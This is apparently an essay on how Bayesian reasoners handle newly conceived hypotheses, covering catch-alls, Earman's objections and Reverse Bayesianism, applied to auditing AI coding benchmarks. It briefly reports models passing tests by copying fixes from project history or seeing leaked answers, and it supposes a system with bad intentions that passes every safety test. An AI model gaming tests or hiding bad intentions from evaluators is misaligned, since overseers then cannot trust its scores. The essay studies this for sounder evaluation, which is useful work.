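Philosophers use the term awareness growth for coming to consider a possibility that one had not considered before. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two kinds with an example. You are deciding whether to see tonight's film, and you know that it will be in French or German and either a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. You then realise that the language could be easy or difficult, which matters because your French and German are poor. Each possibility splits in two, which Steele and Stefánsson call refinement. If you had instead realised that the film could be a drama, you would have added French and German dramas and left the original four possibilities unchanged, which they call expansion.

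| Stage | Number of possibilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 4 | French, thriller |
| After refinement | 8 | French, thriller, difficult |
| After expansion | 6 | French, drama |

The exact definitions use the length of a possibility, which is the number of basic facts in its description. Awareness growth that increases the number of possibilities is pure refinement if at least some of them become longer, and pure expansion if none does. A refinement need not split every possibility (perhaps only the French films vary in difficulty), and someone who thinks of dramas and difficulty at the same moment has both expanded and refined their awareness.

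Adding "leaked" and "not leaked" to the engineers' table splits each of its four possibilities in two, so discovering the leak is a refinement. If the engineers had instead listed explanations for a pass and thought only of skill and luck, memorised answers would have been a third explanation, and the same discovery would have been an expansion. Whether awareness grows by refinement or expansion therefore depends on the list as well as on the fault. Aronowitz notes that philosophers usually treat the difference as one of degree.

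The distinction between refinement and expansion still matters for the arithmetic. Before the test, the engineers gave "incapable, passes" a probability of 0.05. After a refinement, they can at least ask how to divide that 0.05 between models that had seen the answers and models that hadn't, though they chose the number with only lucky guesses in mind. After an expansion, there is no old number to divide. Some philosophers avoid this problem by including a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", from the start. Under another proposal, Reverse Bayesianism, the probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same factor to make room for the new one, so the ratios between them don't change.

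### Two questions about a new idea

Aronowitz separates two questions with an example. She imagines finding pears in her fridge, which raises her probability that her roommate went shopping from about 0.5 to about 0.8. Then she notices that the pears have leaves and no stickers. They could have come from a farm, and it occurs to her that her friend Nina, who grows pears, may have made a surprise visit.

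She now has to decide what to believe about her roommate. Aronowitz uses the term "accommodation problem" for how to fit a possibility into one's probabilities after thinking of it. Aronowitz's "learning problem" is about the earlier step, from the leaves to Nina: whether that step was itself a kind of learning, and what would make it rational to consider one new possibility rather than another.

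How people come up with a new theory may affect how they should accommodate it. People can reach a theory by careful stages, as Kepler may have done when he built a physical theory by analogy, or they can hit on one by chance or hear it from a friend. If a theory's origin should influence how seriously people take it, a rule for accommodating new theories has to consider that origin. Bayesians don't generally regard the invention of theories as part of rationality, so Aronowitz suspects that the accommodation problem may have no solution within their framework.

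The origin of a suspicion matters in benchmarking. An auditor who has read hundreds of a model's attempts and noticed it opening the project's history has a better reason to suspect copying than a rival company that dislikes the ranking. This is partly because the auditor has evidence that the rival lacks. But the auditor's observations also prompted the auditor to consider copying, and conditionalization can represent them as evidence of copying only after copying is among the hypotheses under consideration.

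Evidence can also show that a hypothesis is missing from the list without showing which one. Wenmackers and Romeijn remark that people typically introduce a new hypothesis when all the existing ones make the evidence very improbable, although their formal model leaves out that decision. The food inspector was in this position, because even the better of her two hypotheses gave the result a probability of only three in 10,000. The engineers had no such warning, because they had given the model a 0.5 probability of passing, and it passed. Evaluators who look for faults only after a surprising result will miss a fault that produces believable scores, and it can stay hidden for a long time.

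Research on human learning suggests a more deliberate way to generate hypotheses. Aronowitz describes work by Tenenbaum and colleagues (2011) on how people with no theory of a subject can still generate candidates from abstract knowledge of what theories are like. An evaluator can do something similar with measurement assumptions. If the tasks must be new to the system, the evaluator can ask how a model might get the answers, and think of training data, the project's history and the open internet without having seen any of them cause a failure. But Aronowitz points out that this approach requires the thinker to already have the right background knowledge. An evaluator who has overlooked an assumption entirely will not think of the ways it can fail.

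### Would an ideal reasoner have the problem?

A defender of Bayes' rule could reply that only imperfect people run into these difficulties. An ideal reasoner would have listed every hypothesis from the start, including contaminated strips and leaked answers, and could then revise by conditionalization alone. According to Strevens, standard Bayesian theory does assume that people are aware of every possible theory before they receive any evidence.

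Glymour called this reply beside the point. Bayesians want to explain scientific reasoning by supposing that good scientists are at least approximately ideal Bayesians. But good scientists regularly invent theories after they have seen the evidence and then argue from that evidence, so an account in which this never happens leaves out part of what it was supposed to explain. Garber doubts the ideal itself, because he sees no reason to think that any single language could express every hypothesis science will ever need.

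People who fall short of the ideal could still use it as a guide. The LessWrong entry *problem of old evidence* describes a common Bayesian practice of pretending that all the hypotheses were there "from the very beginning". The engineers could likewise ask how probable they would have thought a leak if somebody had mentioned it before the test. But they now know that there was a leak, and hindsight is likely to make their answer too high. The ideal doesn't determine the number either, because the most common form of Bayesian theory treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief and lets two perfectly rational people start from different priors. The engineers can conclude that they should have given a leak some probability before the test, but not how much.

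## Reserving probability for the unknown, and Earman's objections

The engineers could have given the leak some probability without thinking of it, by setting aside a share for whatever was missing from their list. This share goes to what philosophers call the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the explicitly stated hypotheses is true. A food inspector with a catch-all would divide her probability among a careful kitchen, a careless kitchen and "something else", which would include contaminated strips even before she had thought of them. Aronowitz points out that a catch-all turns expansion into refinement, because every new hypothesis then splits off from an old possibility.

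Statisticians argued about this idea at a forum whose proceedings appeared in 1962. Barnard, in *The “catch-all” factor*, objected that probabilities add up to 1 only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Leonard Savage answered that anyone can complete the list by adding "something else". He thought the probability of "something else" was usually very small, and that the method would work for people who could sincerely believe this.

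In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony argued that the share should be larger. According to Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990), Shimony reasoned that science is difficult and frustrating, so the stated hypotheses should get fairly low probabilities and the catch-all a fairly high one. Wenmackers and Romeijn report that he also advised against giving the catch-all a numerical weight. The two pieces of advice are compatible, since people can think their list is probably incomplete and still have no grounds for choosing 0.6 over 0.8. But without a number for the catch-all, the stated hypotheses can't have numerical probabilities either, because all the probabilities must add up to 1.

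Savage's condition is hard to meet in benchmarking. After the audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, few evaluators could honestly say that an unknown fault in a coding test is very improbable. Suppose an evaluator ignores Shimony's advice about numbers and assigns 0.80 to the hypotheses already listed and 0.20 to "some fault we have not thought of".

### Shaving off

John Earman describes how to use such a reserve in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, they "shave off" its probability from the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn quote Earman as calling the catch-all "a well for initial probabilities for as yet unborn theories". An evaluator who now thinks of a leak might move 0.10 from the reserve to the leak. The other 0.80 stays where it was, so the evaluator doesn't have to reconsider anything else.

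Earman was not satisfied with this. One objection is that later hypotheses get smaller and smaller shares. Suppose each newcomer takes half of what is left in the reserve:

| Newcomer | Its share | Left in the reserve | Likelihood ratio it needs to draw level with the original 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 to 1 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.05 | 16 to 1 |
| Third | 0.025 | 0.025 | 32 to 1 |
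| Fourth | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 64 to 1 |
| Fifth | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 128 to 1 |

The tenth newcomer would need evidence that favoured it 4,096 to 1. Earman worried that a theory could eventually start with a probability so low "as to stand not much of a fighting chance".

Other ways of dividing the reserve have the same problem as halving. If each new hypothesis gets 0.01, a reserve of 0.20 runs out after twenty, and the twenty-first gets nothing. A hypothesis's share therefore depends on when somebody thought of it. Under halving, if the evaluator thinks of leaked training data first and of copying from the project's history fifth, the leak starts out sixteen times as probable as the copying.

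That would be reasonable if people thought of the most probable faults first, but the history of coding benchmarks gives little support for this. OpenAI's screeners were already checking for over-strict tests in 2024, while many users of SWE-Bench Pro didn't hear about copying until 2026. Yet Jain's audit found that most of one model's successes were copied.

Earman was writing about scientific theories, which usually exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Faults in a benchmark can occur together, as they did in SWE-Bench Pro, which had over-strict tests, lenient tests and open histories. An evaluator can therefore give the fifth fault as much probability as the first, as long as the chance that at least one fault is real stays within the reserve. That condition still limits the probabilities. If five independent faults each have a probability of 0.10, the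 chance that at least one is real is 41%, which is twice the reserve.

The evaluator could also add to the reserve after each discovery, but the extra probability would have to come from the 0.80, which shaving off was supposed to leave unchanged. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the problem by never fixing the size of the catch-all, and they accept that Earman's worry returns once that size is fixed.

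### Discoveries that change the possibilities themselves

Earman also objected that shaving off misdescribes scientific revolutions. *Bayes or Bust?* distinguishes two forms of theory change. In the mildest form, someone states a possibility that was always within the range of theories worth taking seriously but that nobody had recognised. In the more radical form, "the space of possibilities is itself significantly altered". Shaving off suits the first form, where the new theory was already part of the catch-all and only needed a name.

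For an evaluator who has reserved probability for unknown faults, leaked answers are a mild change. METR's study of SWE-bench Verified is closer to a radical one. Before it, an evaluator might have divided models into those that can fix a project's bugs and those that can't. METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. "Can fix bugs" now covers two abilities, writing a patch that passes the tests and writing one that the project would accept, and a model can have the first without the second. The old hypotheses did not distinguish these abilities, and moving probability out of the reserve does not separate them, so the evaluator has to divide up the 0.80 again.

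A discovery can also change how the evidence should be described. Wenmackers and Romeijn note that the food inspector first took her results to mean that five dishes were infected. Once she doubts the strips, she can say only that five dishes appeared to be infected. Similarly, an evaluator who recorded that a model "solved 80% of the tasks" may have to say instead that it "submitted patches that passed the tests on 80% of the tasks". A reserve sets aside probability for missing explanations of the evidence, but it provides no way to withdraw a description of the evidence that the evaluator has already treated as certain.

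People can miss possibilities because of an assumption built into the question. Savage's example at the forum was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Asking for it assumes that it exists, but for all Savage knew, californium turned straight into gas or, like glass, had no definite melting point. Asking what share of bugs a model can fix similarly assumes that there is a single share, but GPT-5.4's score on SWE-Bench Pro depended on which tools it had.

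The line between the two forms is blurred. Wenmackers and Romeijn observe that the same new hypothesis can be mild for someone whose probabilities already cover the catch-all and radical for someone whose probabilities don't. An evaluator can make more discoveries count as mild by starting with a broader catch-all, such as "something is wrong with the test or with our idea of what it measures". But the broader the catch-all, the less anyone can say about what would follow if it were true.

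Earman rejected the idea of limiting Bayesianism to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", the long periods between revolutions when researchers work within an accepted framework. If every transfer of probability from the catch-all counts as a revolution, then revolutions "occur with monotonous frequency" (quoted by Aronowitz), which leaves hardly any room for Bayesian reasoning.

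In benchmarking, the periods between discoveries of faults can be very short. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped it over copying in mid-June, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. An evaluator who trusted the calculation only between discoveries could have used it for about four months, and then for a few more weeks. The faults were also present during those periods, so the lack of discoveries meant only that the evaluator hadn't heard of them.

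This objection is weaker if only radical changes count as revolutions, since shaving off can handle mild ones. The evaluator would then need a reliable way to tell radical changes from mild ones.

### How probable is a pass if "something else" is true?

Even if the reserve never ran low, the evaluator couldn't update on a test result without knowing how probable that result is under every hypothesis, including the catch-all. Barnard asked Savage how probable it is that a penny comes up heads given "something else", which nobody knows because "something else" doesn't describe a penny. Savage admitted that such probabilities were likely to be particularly vague, and called this "an unpleasant reality".

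Salmon considers the number impossible to estimate and gives an example from the nineteenth century, when physicists were choosing between the particle and wave theories of light. David Brewster had found that some gases block light of one exact colour but let through light of almost the same colour, which neither theory could explain. The explanation turned out to involve the structure of atoms and helped to overthrow classical physics, so with hindsight the catch-all was a strong candidate. But no physicist in 1831 could have said how probable Brewster's finding was if both theories were false, because, according to Salmon, that would have required guessing the future of science.

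The evaluator with a reserve of 0.20 has the same difficulty after a single pass. Suppose that the engineers' pass rates, 0.9 for a capable model and 0.1 for an incapable one, hold for a sound test. The evaluator has no reason to connect an unknown fault with the model's ability, so capable and incapable models each get half of the 0.80 and half of the 0.20. Call the chance that a capable model passes a test with the unknown fault *a*, and the chance that an incapable one does *b*. Then:

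P(capable given a pass) = (0.36 + 0.10*a*) / (0.40 + 0.10*a* + 0.10*b*)

If the unknown fault is like a leak and lets every model pass, *a* and *b* are both 1 and the answer is 0.77. If it is like an over-strict test and fails every model, *a* and *b* are both 0 and the answer is 0.90. Stranger faults, which help only one kind of model, could give anything from 0.72 to 0.92. The audits of real benchmarks found some faults that raised scores and others that lowered them, so they don't settle which values to use.

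With a reserve of 0.01, the whole range would shrink to between 0.89 and 0.90. But Fitelson and Thomason (2008) show in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* that leaving a tiny reserve out of the calculation can make the result badly wrong.

They imagine an urn of a million billion balls and 26 theories about its contents, named A to Z. Theory A has a probability of about 0.5, theory B about 0.25, and so on down to theory Z, at about 1.5 in 100 million. If theory A is true, every ball is marked A except one, which is marked Z. Theories B to Y are the same, but with their own letters in place of A. If theory Z is true, every ball is marked Z. Somebody draws a ball marked Z.

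The draw makes theory Z almost certain and reduces the probability of theory A from 0.5 to about 3 in 100 million. (The paper prints 3 in 10 million, but its own figures give the smaller number.) Suppose instead that the person had left out theories X, Y and Z because their combined probability was only about one in ten million. All the remaining theories make the draw equally improbable, so the most informative ball in the urn would leave their probabilities unchanged, with theory A still at 0.5.

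Fitelson and Thomason conclude that it is safe to ignore very improbable theories if either at least one of the theories in the calculation makes the evidence reasonably probable or none of the ignored theories does. An evaluator can check the first condition, but can't check the second if the ignored theories include ones that nobody has thought of.

The engineers' pass meets the first condition because a capable model passes with probability 0.9. A score of 98 out of 100 on a test with five wrong answers in its key does not meet it, because mathematical skill alone cannot make that score likely. An evaluator who compares only "excellent" with "mediocre" will therefore get a nearly meaningless answer. The hypothesis that the model has seen the key could start with a probability of one in a million and still be more likely than not once the score is known.

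Meeting the first condition doesn't help much when the probability being estimated is tiny, as it often is in safety testing. In the naive argument, a thousand clean tests reduce the odds that a system has bad intentions from even to less than one in 20,000. If the evaluator had reserved a probability of 0.001 for a system with bad intentions and a fault that lets it pass every test, the odds after those thousand tests would be about one in 490. A million more clean tests would lower them only to about one in 500. The final figure depends almost entirely on the 0.001, which the evaluator made up.

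### Comparing only the stated hypotheses

Salmon proposes to do without the missing number. Following Kuhn, Salmon argues that scientists are always choosing between rival theories and never judge one in isolation. For two theories, T₁ and T₂, the comparison needs only their own probabilities:

P(T₁ given E) / P(T₂ given E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E given T₁) / P(E given T₂)]

The catch-all affects both posteriors in the same way, so it cancels out of their ratio. In the evaluator's example, "sound test, capable model" ends up nine times as probable as "sound test, incapable model" whatever *a* and *b* are. The problem of dwindling shares also disappears, because a new hypothesis doesn't take its probability from a reserve. The evaluator only has to judge how plausible the new hypothesis is compared with its rivals.

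In exchange, Salmon gives up assigning a probability to any single theory. The evaluator can say that, if the test is sound, the model is nine times as likely to be capable as incapable, but can't give the overall probability that it is capable. The comparison may be enough for a company choosing between two models, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough to release needs to know more than that it is probably safer than another one.

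Dennis Lindley, another statistician at the forum, similarly regarded a posterior as conditional on nothing new turning up, and was content to give new hypotheses some small probability ε. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1 and that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance".

Barnard also saw a practical danger in conditional probabilities. If one experiment gives a probability of one third that a penny is unbiased, and another gives the same figure for a second penny, the two figures needn't justify the same decision, because the experimenters may have considered different alternatives. Benchmark results have this problem too. "Capable, with probability 0.9" is worth more from an evaluator who has checked thirty kinds of fault than from one who has checked three. The statistician E. S. Pearson said that people start out knowing that the probabilities are conditional,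 but "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

Even a stated hypothesis can be too vague to determine how probable the evidence is. In Salmon's example, Copernicus's theory implied that the stars should seem to shift during the year as the earth moves around the sun, but astronomers saw no shift. The theory could explain this only by assuming that the stars are enormously far away. That assumption made the observation probable, but it seemed implausible at the time, which lowered the probability of the theory and assumption together. An evaluator can make a vague suspicion more specific in the same way. "Something is wrong with the test" predicts no particular score, whereas "the model read the fix in the project's history" predicts high scores and traces in the records of its attempts. The evaluator then has to judge how plausible the more specific hypothesis is.

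### Where a newcomer's probability could come from

Salmon's comparison still needs a starting probability for each new theory, at least relative to its rivals. Maher (1995), in *Probabilities for new theories*, maintains that Bayesian theory can identify the sorts of methods people should use to assign probabilities to theories they had never considered, and that it allows the probabilities of existing theories to change as a result.

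If existing theories can lose probability, a new theory is no longer limited to what remains in the reserve, and the fifth fault can start with as high a probability as the first. Maher gives up the main attraction of shaving off, which was that earlier conclusions did not have to change. The evaluator must be ready to reconsider the 0.80 after every discovery. Knowing the right sort of method also doesn't guarantee a single answer, and two careful evaluators might give the same fault initial probabilities of 0.02 and 0.2.

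In *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010) arrange hypotheses in levels, with specific hypotheses at the bottom and general theories, some of which correspond to Kuhn's frameworks, higher up. The general theories guide learning about the specific hypotheses, and evidence about the specific hypotheses can also change the general theories. Henderson and colleagues argue that this structure helps with the problem of new theories.

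An evaluator could apply the idea by starting from a general theory that when a test leaves open a route to the answers, models tend to use it. Suppose the theory implies that a model uses any given open route with probability 0.3. The evaluator then assigns 0.3 to leaked training data when they think of it, and does the same for the project's history, even if it is the fifth route on the list. If audits keep finding that models used the open routes, the general theory gains support against its rivals, and the evaluator can assign the next route a higher initial probability.

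This approach can't cover every possible surprise, because the evaluator needs the general theory beforehand and it has to be about the right thing. The wrong answers in FrontierMath had nothing to do with the routes models take, so an evaluator would have needed a second general theory, about the mistakes people make when they write answer keys. The list of general theories can also be incomplete. If the evaluator adds "some other general theory" to it, Barnard can again ask how probable heads would be if that theory were true.

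## Rules that keep the old probability ratios

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that nobody can assign a probability to the catch-all hypothesis, "something else". Their method for adding hypotheses, open-minded Bayesianism, keeps the catch-all on the list but gives no definite value to its probability or to the probability of the evidence if it is true. A new hypothesis splits off from the catch-all, and the older hypotheses keep their probability ratios to one another.

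### The inspector's numbers

The food inspector has five positive strips from five dishes. At first she considers only two hypotheses, a careful kitchen and a careless one, and gives each a probability of 1/2. When she begins to suspect the strips, she adds faulty strips as a third hypothesis and resets the starting probabilities to 1/3 each, as if she had thought of all three before the test.

| Hypothesis | Probability of five positives | Posterior with two hypotheses | Posterior with three |
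|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0000003 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Careless kitchen | 0.00032 | 0.9999997 | 0.0003 |
| Bad strips | 1 | not considered | 0.9997 |

"Careless" is still 3.2 million times as probable as "careful", but "bad strips" is now 3,125 times as probable as "careless" (1 / 0.00032). The probability of "careless" has fallen from near certainty to about one in 3,000, although the inspector has tested no more dishes. The old evidence now supports a hypothesis she hadn't thought of when she collected it.

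This result partly depends on the equal priors. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using base rates to set priors after the fact. If the inspector knew that one in a thousand batches of strips was contaminated, and divided the remaining probability equally between the two kinds of kitchen, "bad strips" would be only about six times as probable as "careless".

The prior matters most when somebody invents a hypothesis to fit the results. For example, somebody might suggest that the cook recognised the inspector and deliberately infected the five dishes she ordered. This would also make five positives certain, so it would be as probable as "bad strips" unless it had a lower prior. Likewise, an evaluator with a puzzling benchmark score can always invent a fault that would have produced that exact score.

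### The vocal, silent and hybrid versions

In the vocal version of open-minded Bayesianism, symbols stand in for the missing numbers. Let τ be the prior of the catch-all and *x* the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. The two kitchens share what is left, so each starts at ½(1 − τ). The probability of five positives, E, is then:

P(E) = ½(1 − τ) × 0.0000000001 + ½(1 − τ) × 0.00032 + τ*x*

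Bayes' rule gives the posterior of a careless kitchen:

P(careless given E) = ½(1 − τ) × 0.00032 / P(E)

The inspector can't calculate this without τ and *x*, and they make a large difference. If τ is 0.01, the answer is 99% when *x* is 0.0001 and 3% when *x* is 0.5. But she can still compare the two kitchens:

P(careless given E) / P(careful given E) = [½(1 − τ) × 0.00032] / [½(1 − τ) × 0.0000000001] = 3,200,000

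P(E) and ½(1 − τ) cancel, as the catch-all did in Salmon's comparison of two theories. Unknowns cancel only from ratios, so the inspector can't say how many percentage points the strips added to the probability of "careless", whose prior and posterior contain different unknown factors.

When she thinks of bad strips, she divides τ into a prior for the new hypothesis and a smaller remainder for the new catch-all. The priors of the two kitchens don't change. Let *q* be the new hypothesis's share of the prior probability of all three named hypotheses. Then:

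P(bad strips given E) / P(careless given E) = (*q* × 1) / [(1 − *q*) × ½ × 0.00032]

With *q* at 1/3, this is 3,125. The prior of the new catch-all has cancelled, along with the probability of the evidence under it.

The silent version has no symbols for the catch-all. Every probability is conditional on the truth being among the named hypotheses. When a new hypothesis arrives, the inspector gives it a probability *r* in light of the evidence she already has, and reduces all the others by the same factor:

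P_new(H) = (1 − *r*) × P_old(H)

This is easier to work with, but it doesn't determine *r*. The inspector could choose 0.01 as easily as 0.9997, and Wenmackers and Romeijn admit that the five positive strips might then not affect the result.

They therefore recommend combining the two versions. The inspector uses the silent version as long as her list of hypotheses stays the same. When she adds a hypothesis, she switches to the vocal version, assigns the new hypothesis a prior as if it had been on the list from the start, calculates how probable it makes the old evidence, and rescales the probabilities of the other hypotheses. She then returns to the silent version until new doubts arise. This follows Kuhn's distinction between normal science, for which the silent version is enough, and revolutions, which call for the vocal one.

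### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists reached the same treatment of ratios through the theory of choice. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) describe a person by the acts they think they can choose and the consequences they think those acts can have. A state of the world specifies the consequence of every act, so two acts and two consequences make four states. Discovering a third consequence increases the number of states to nine, which is an expansion. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the four states in two, which is a refinement.

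Karni and Vierø also cover the discovery of a link between a familiar act and a familiar consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but had not conceived of a link between them. In the model, such a link has a probability of zero until someone discovers it.

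In all three cases, the rule for any two old possibilities A and B with probabilities above zero is:

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

Conditionalization and Reverse Bayesianism undo each other. Conditionalization removes possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest, while Reverse Bayesianism adds possibilities and scales down the probabilities of the old ones. If the inspector gives bad strips some probability and a laboratory then proves that the strips were clean, conditionalizing on that result returns her to exactly the probabilities she had before she thought of bad strips.

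Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences. Suppose that, before the inspector doubts her strips, a bookmaker offers her a choice between two bets. One pays $1 if the kitchen is careless, and the other pays $3.2 million if it is careful. If every dollar is worth the same to her, she is indifferent, because "careless" is 3.2 million times as probable. Then she realizes that the strips may be bad, and the bookmaker says neither bet pays if they are. The new possibility affects both bets equally, so it seems to give her no reason to prefer one. If she is still indifferent, the ratio must still be 3.2 million to one.

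The assumption behind this argument is called awareness consistency. Karni and Vierø compare it to Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two options should not depend on circumstances in which both have the same result. Awareness consistency is persuasive when the new possibility does not affect how the old ones compare. That is doubtful if the new possibility is a fault in the strips that produced the 3.2 million.

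The rule is also attractive because it changes as little as possible. Wenmackers and Romeijn present it as a counterpart to Bayes' rule, which also preserves ratios. Karni and Vierø add that people can keep using their picture of the world as a guide after it proves incomplete. This would save an evaluator a lot of work. After comparing thirty explanations of a score, they would only need to judge how the thirty-first compares with the others.

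Some discoveries also rule out an old possibility. In an example from Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø's 2020 paper, also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, an injured athlete thinks that a painkiller gives a 50% chance of competing next month. The athlete then discovers that the drug is addictive, which adds the possibility of never competing again and rules out competing next month. Karni and colleagues preserve the ratios only among the possibilities that remain. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) also generalises the rule by adding a conditioning step. The engineers with the leaked test need such a step because they learned in one conversation that a leak was possible and that one had happened.

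### How much probability the newcomer gets

The ratio rule doesn't determine the probability of the new possibility. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has no rule for choosing priors either. In both cases, an economist can infer a person's probabilities from their choices. That defence is reasonable for a theory of how people behave, but less useful to an evaluator deciding what probability to assign to a leak, because the bets they would accept reflect only what they already think.

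Later economists added conditions. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a buyer or employer who discovers new types of people they might be dealing with. Its condition, called wariness, requires them to give at least some of the new types a probability above zero. This prevents them from ignoring the discovery altogether, but a probability of one in a billion would satisfy the condition.

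Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2020), in *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism*, add the assumption that the outcomes of different acts are independent. They apply it to a safety regulator who believes that one of a company's activities is risky and the other is safe. Suppose the risky activity has a 20% chance of causing harm, and the regulator discovers that the "safe" one has a 10% chance. Reverse Bayesianism reduces the probabilities of the old possibilities by a tenth, so the probability that only the risky activity causes harm falls from 20% to 18%. The remaining 10% goes to cases where the "safe" activity causes harm, but the rule doesn't determine how often the risky activity also causes harm in those cases. The risky activity's total chance of causing harm could be anywhere from 18% to 28%. If the activities are independent, it stays at 20%.

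Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the regulator learns the 10% as part of the discovery, so their method spreads the probability of a new possibility over the detailed possibilities but does not set that probability. Independence can also fail. For example, the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. Leaks in two benchmarks built from the same websites would be related in a similar way.

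There is a formula for the newcomer's number in one special case, when new things turn up through repeated sampling. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, takes it from statistical work on the discovery of species. After T draws that have turned up K different kinds:

P(next draw is a new kind) = (αK + θ) / (T + θ)

A larger θ means a stronger initial expectation of novelty, and a larger α means that each past novelty raises the expectation of further ones by more. Setting α to 0 and θ to 1 gives a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838.

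Suppose an auditor has examined 20 faulty benchmarks, each with one main fault, and found four kinds of fault. De Morgan's rule gives a 1 in 21 chance, about 5%, that the next faulty benchmark has a new kind. With α at 0.5, the chance is 3 in 21, or about 14%. If a fifth kind appears, De Morgan's rule gives it a 1 in 22 chance of appearing again in the next faulty benchmark, and the probability ratios among the first four kinds stay the same.

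The auditor still has to choose α and θ. The formula also assumes that the order of the draws doesn't affect their probability, so a familiar kind followed by a new one is exactly as probable as the reverse. Audits rarely meet this assumption, because auditors look harder for faults they have recently heard about. The formula can't help the inspector, who came to suspect her strips by thinking about them and has no past cases to count.

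Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, objects instead that the rule puts too much trust in the old probabilities. If people formed them from an incomplete list of possibilities, it is unclear why the ratios should stay the same once they discover that something was missing. Schipper therefore considers a person who is unsure which probabilities to start from and uses whichever set seems most likely to be right.

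Suppose the person has 90% confidence in a set that gives a claim even odds and 10% confidence in a set that gives it two to one. When they become aware of a new distinction, they have to extend each set to cover it. If the first set can be extended in ten equally plausible ways, each version gets 9%. The second set, with only one extension, still has 10% and is now the favourite. The person switches from even odds to two to one, although their confidence in the original sets hasn't changed. This happens only because they use a single set, the one they trust most. Someone who averaged over all the sets, weighted by confidence, would keep the same odds. The switch in Schipper's example therefore comes more from picking a favourite than from the ratio rule, though the complaint that prompted the example remains.

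### How far this answers Earman

Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid Earman's dwindling shares by never fixing the size of the reserve, τ, but their equal priors still set a lower bound on it. The two kitchens each started at ½(1 − τ), so for bad strips to have had the same prior, τ must have been more than 1/3. For ten new hypotheses to have each had the same prior as each of the original two, τ would have to be more than 5/6, which leaves less than 1/6 for both kitchens together.

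Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this consequence and suggest thinking of τ as extremely close to 1. Late hypotheses can then start with as much probability as the early ones, because the early ones never had much. This is harder for the evaluator who had committed 0.80 to the listed hypotheses. To give ten new hypotheses comparable probabilities, the evaluator would have to admit that 0.80 was far too high.

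These rules only partly answer Earman's objection about scientific revolutions. Wenmackers and Romeijn deal with new hypotheses about a fixed range of possible evidence, and say that changes to the range itself are generally more radical. METR's study of SWE-bench Verified involved such a change, because the benchmark recorded whether a patch passed its tests but not what a maintainer thought of it. Karni and Vierø can represent this change by splitting "passes" into "passes and accepted" and "passes and rejected". Their rule then keeps the old ratio of passes to failures, which is sensible because the study didn't change how many patches had passed. Schipper thinks the rule is less plausible for transformative discoveries, which may give people reason to reconsider everything they had believed.

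Some philosophers doubt that a new rule is needed. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesianism can handle awareness growth as refinement, because people who become aware of something new are learning to distinguish possibilities they previously lumped together. The vocal version is close to this view, since every new hypothesis in it is part of the old catch-all. On either view, the evaluator still has to decide how much probability to give the new hypothesis.

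Keeping the list open also has a long-run drawback. If the true hypothesis is on a standard Bayesian's list from the start, enough evidence is guaranteed to bring the Bayesian's predictions into line with it. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal loses this guarantee, and offers a forward-looking version that keeps a form of it.

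### Acting on a conditional conclusion

Wenmackers and Romeijn say they accept the other drawback, which is that every conclusion is conditional. Their inspector can say how probable a careless kitchen is if the truth is among the hypotheses she has named. But she has to decide whether to close the restaurant even though the truth may be something else.

A company deciding whether to release an AI model has the same difficulty. Suppose it would gain 1 unit by releasing a safe model and lose 50 by releasing a dangerous one. Its tests give a 0.99 probability that the model is safe, if the truth is among the hypotheses considered. Under that assumption, the expected gain from release is 0.49 units (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50).

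Now suppose that if the truth is not on the list, the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Releasing it would then have an expected loss of 24.5. Taking both cases together, the company should hold the model back if, after the test results, the probability that the truth is not on the list is more than about 2%.

If the loss from a bad model would be only 2 units, as it might be for a coding assistant whose work people check, release would be worthwhile as long as that probability stayed below about 66%. Many companies could then act on a conditional conclusion without a closer estimate of the probability. If the loss could be 50 units, the company has to be confident that the probability is below 2%, which is hard to justify when evaluators keep finding faults that nobody had listed.

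Some economists assign a probability to surprise itself. According to *Unintended Consequences* (2026), people who choose by their current beliefs act as if they were certain that one of the models they are considering is true, even if they have had to abandon earlier beliefs several times. The paper adds estimates of how likely each action is to produce a surprise and how good or bad it would be to have to abandon one's current beliefs. Karni and Vierø (2016) similarly include the probability of discovering an unknown consequence and a value for consequences that nobody can yet describe. The company could use such estimates to compare immediate release with a small trial, in which a surprise would do less damage.

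Assigning a probability to surprise fixes the size of the catch-all, which brings back Earman's worry about dwindling shares. But the company needs that number only for the decision at hand and can set a new one after the next discovery. If it then decides that the catch-all should have been larger, it can scale down the probabilities of all the named hypotheses by the same factor, which leaves their ratios unchanged.

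## Why a discovered fault in the test can change the old ratios

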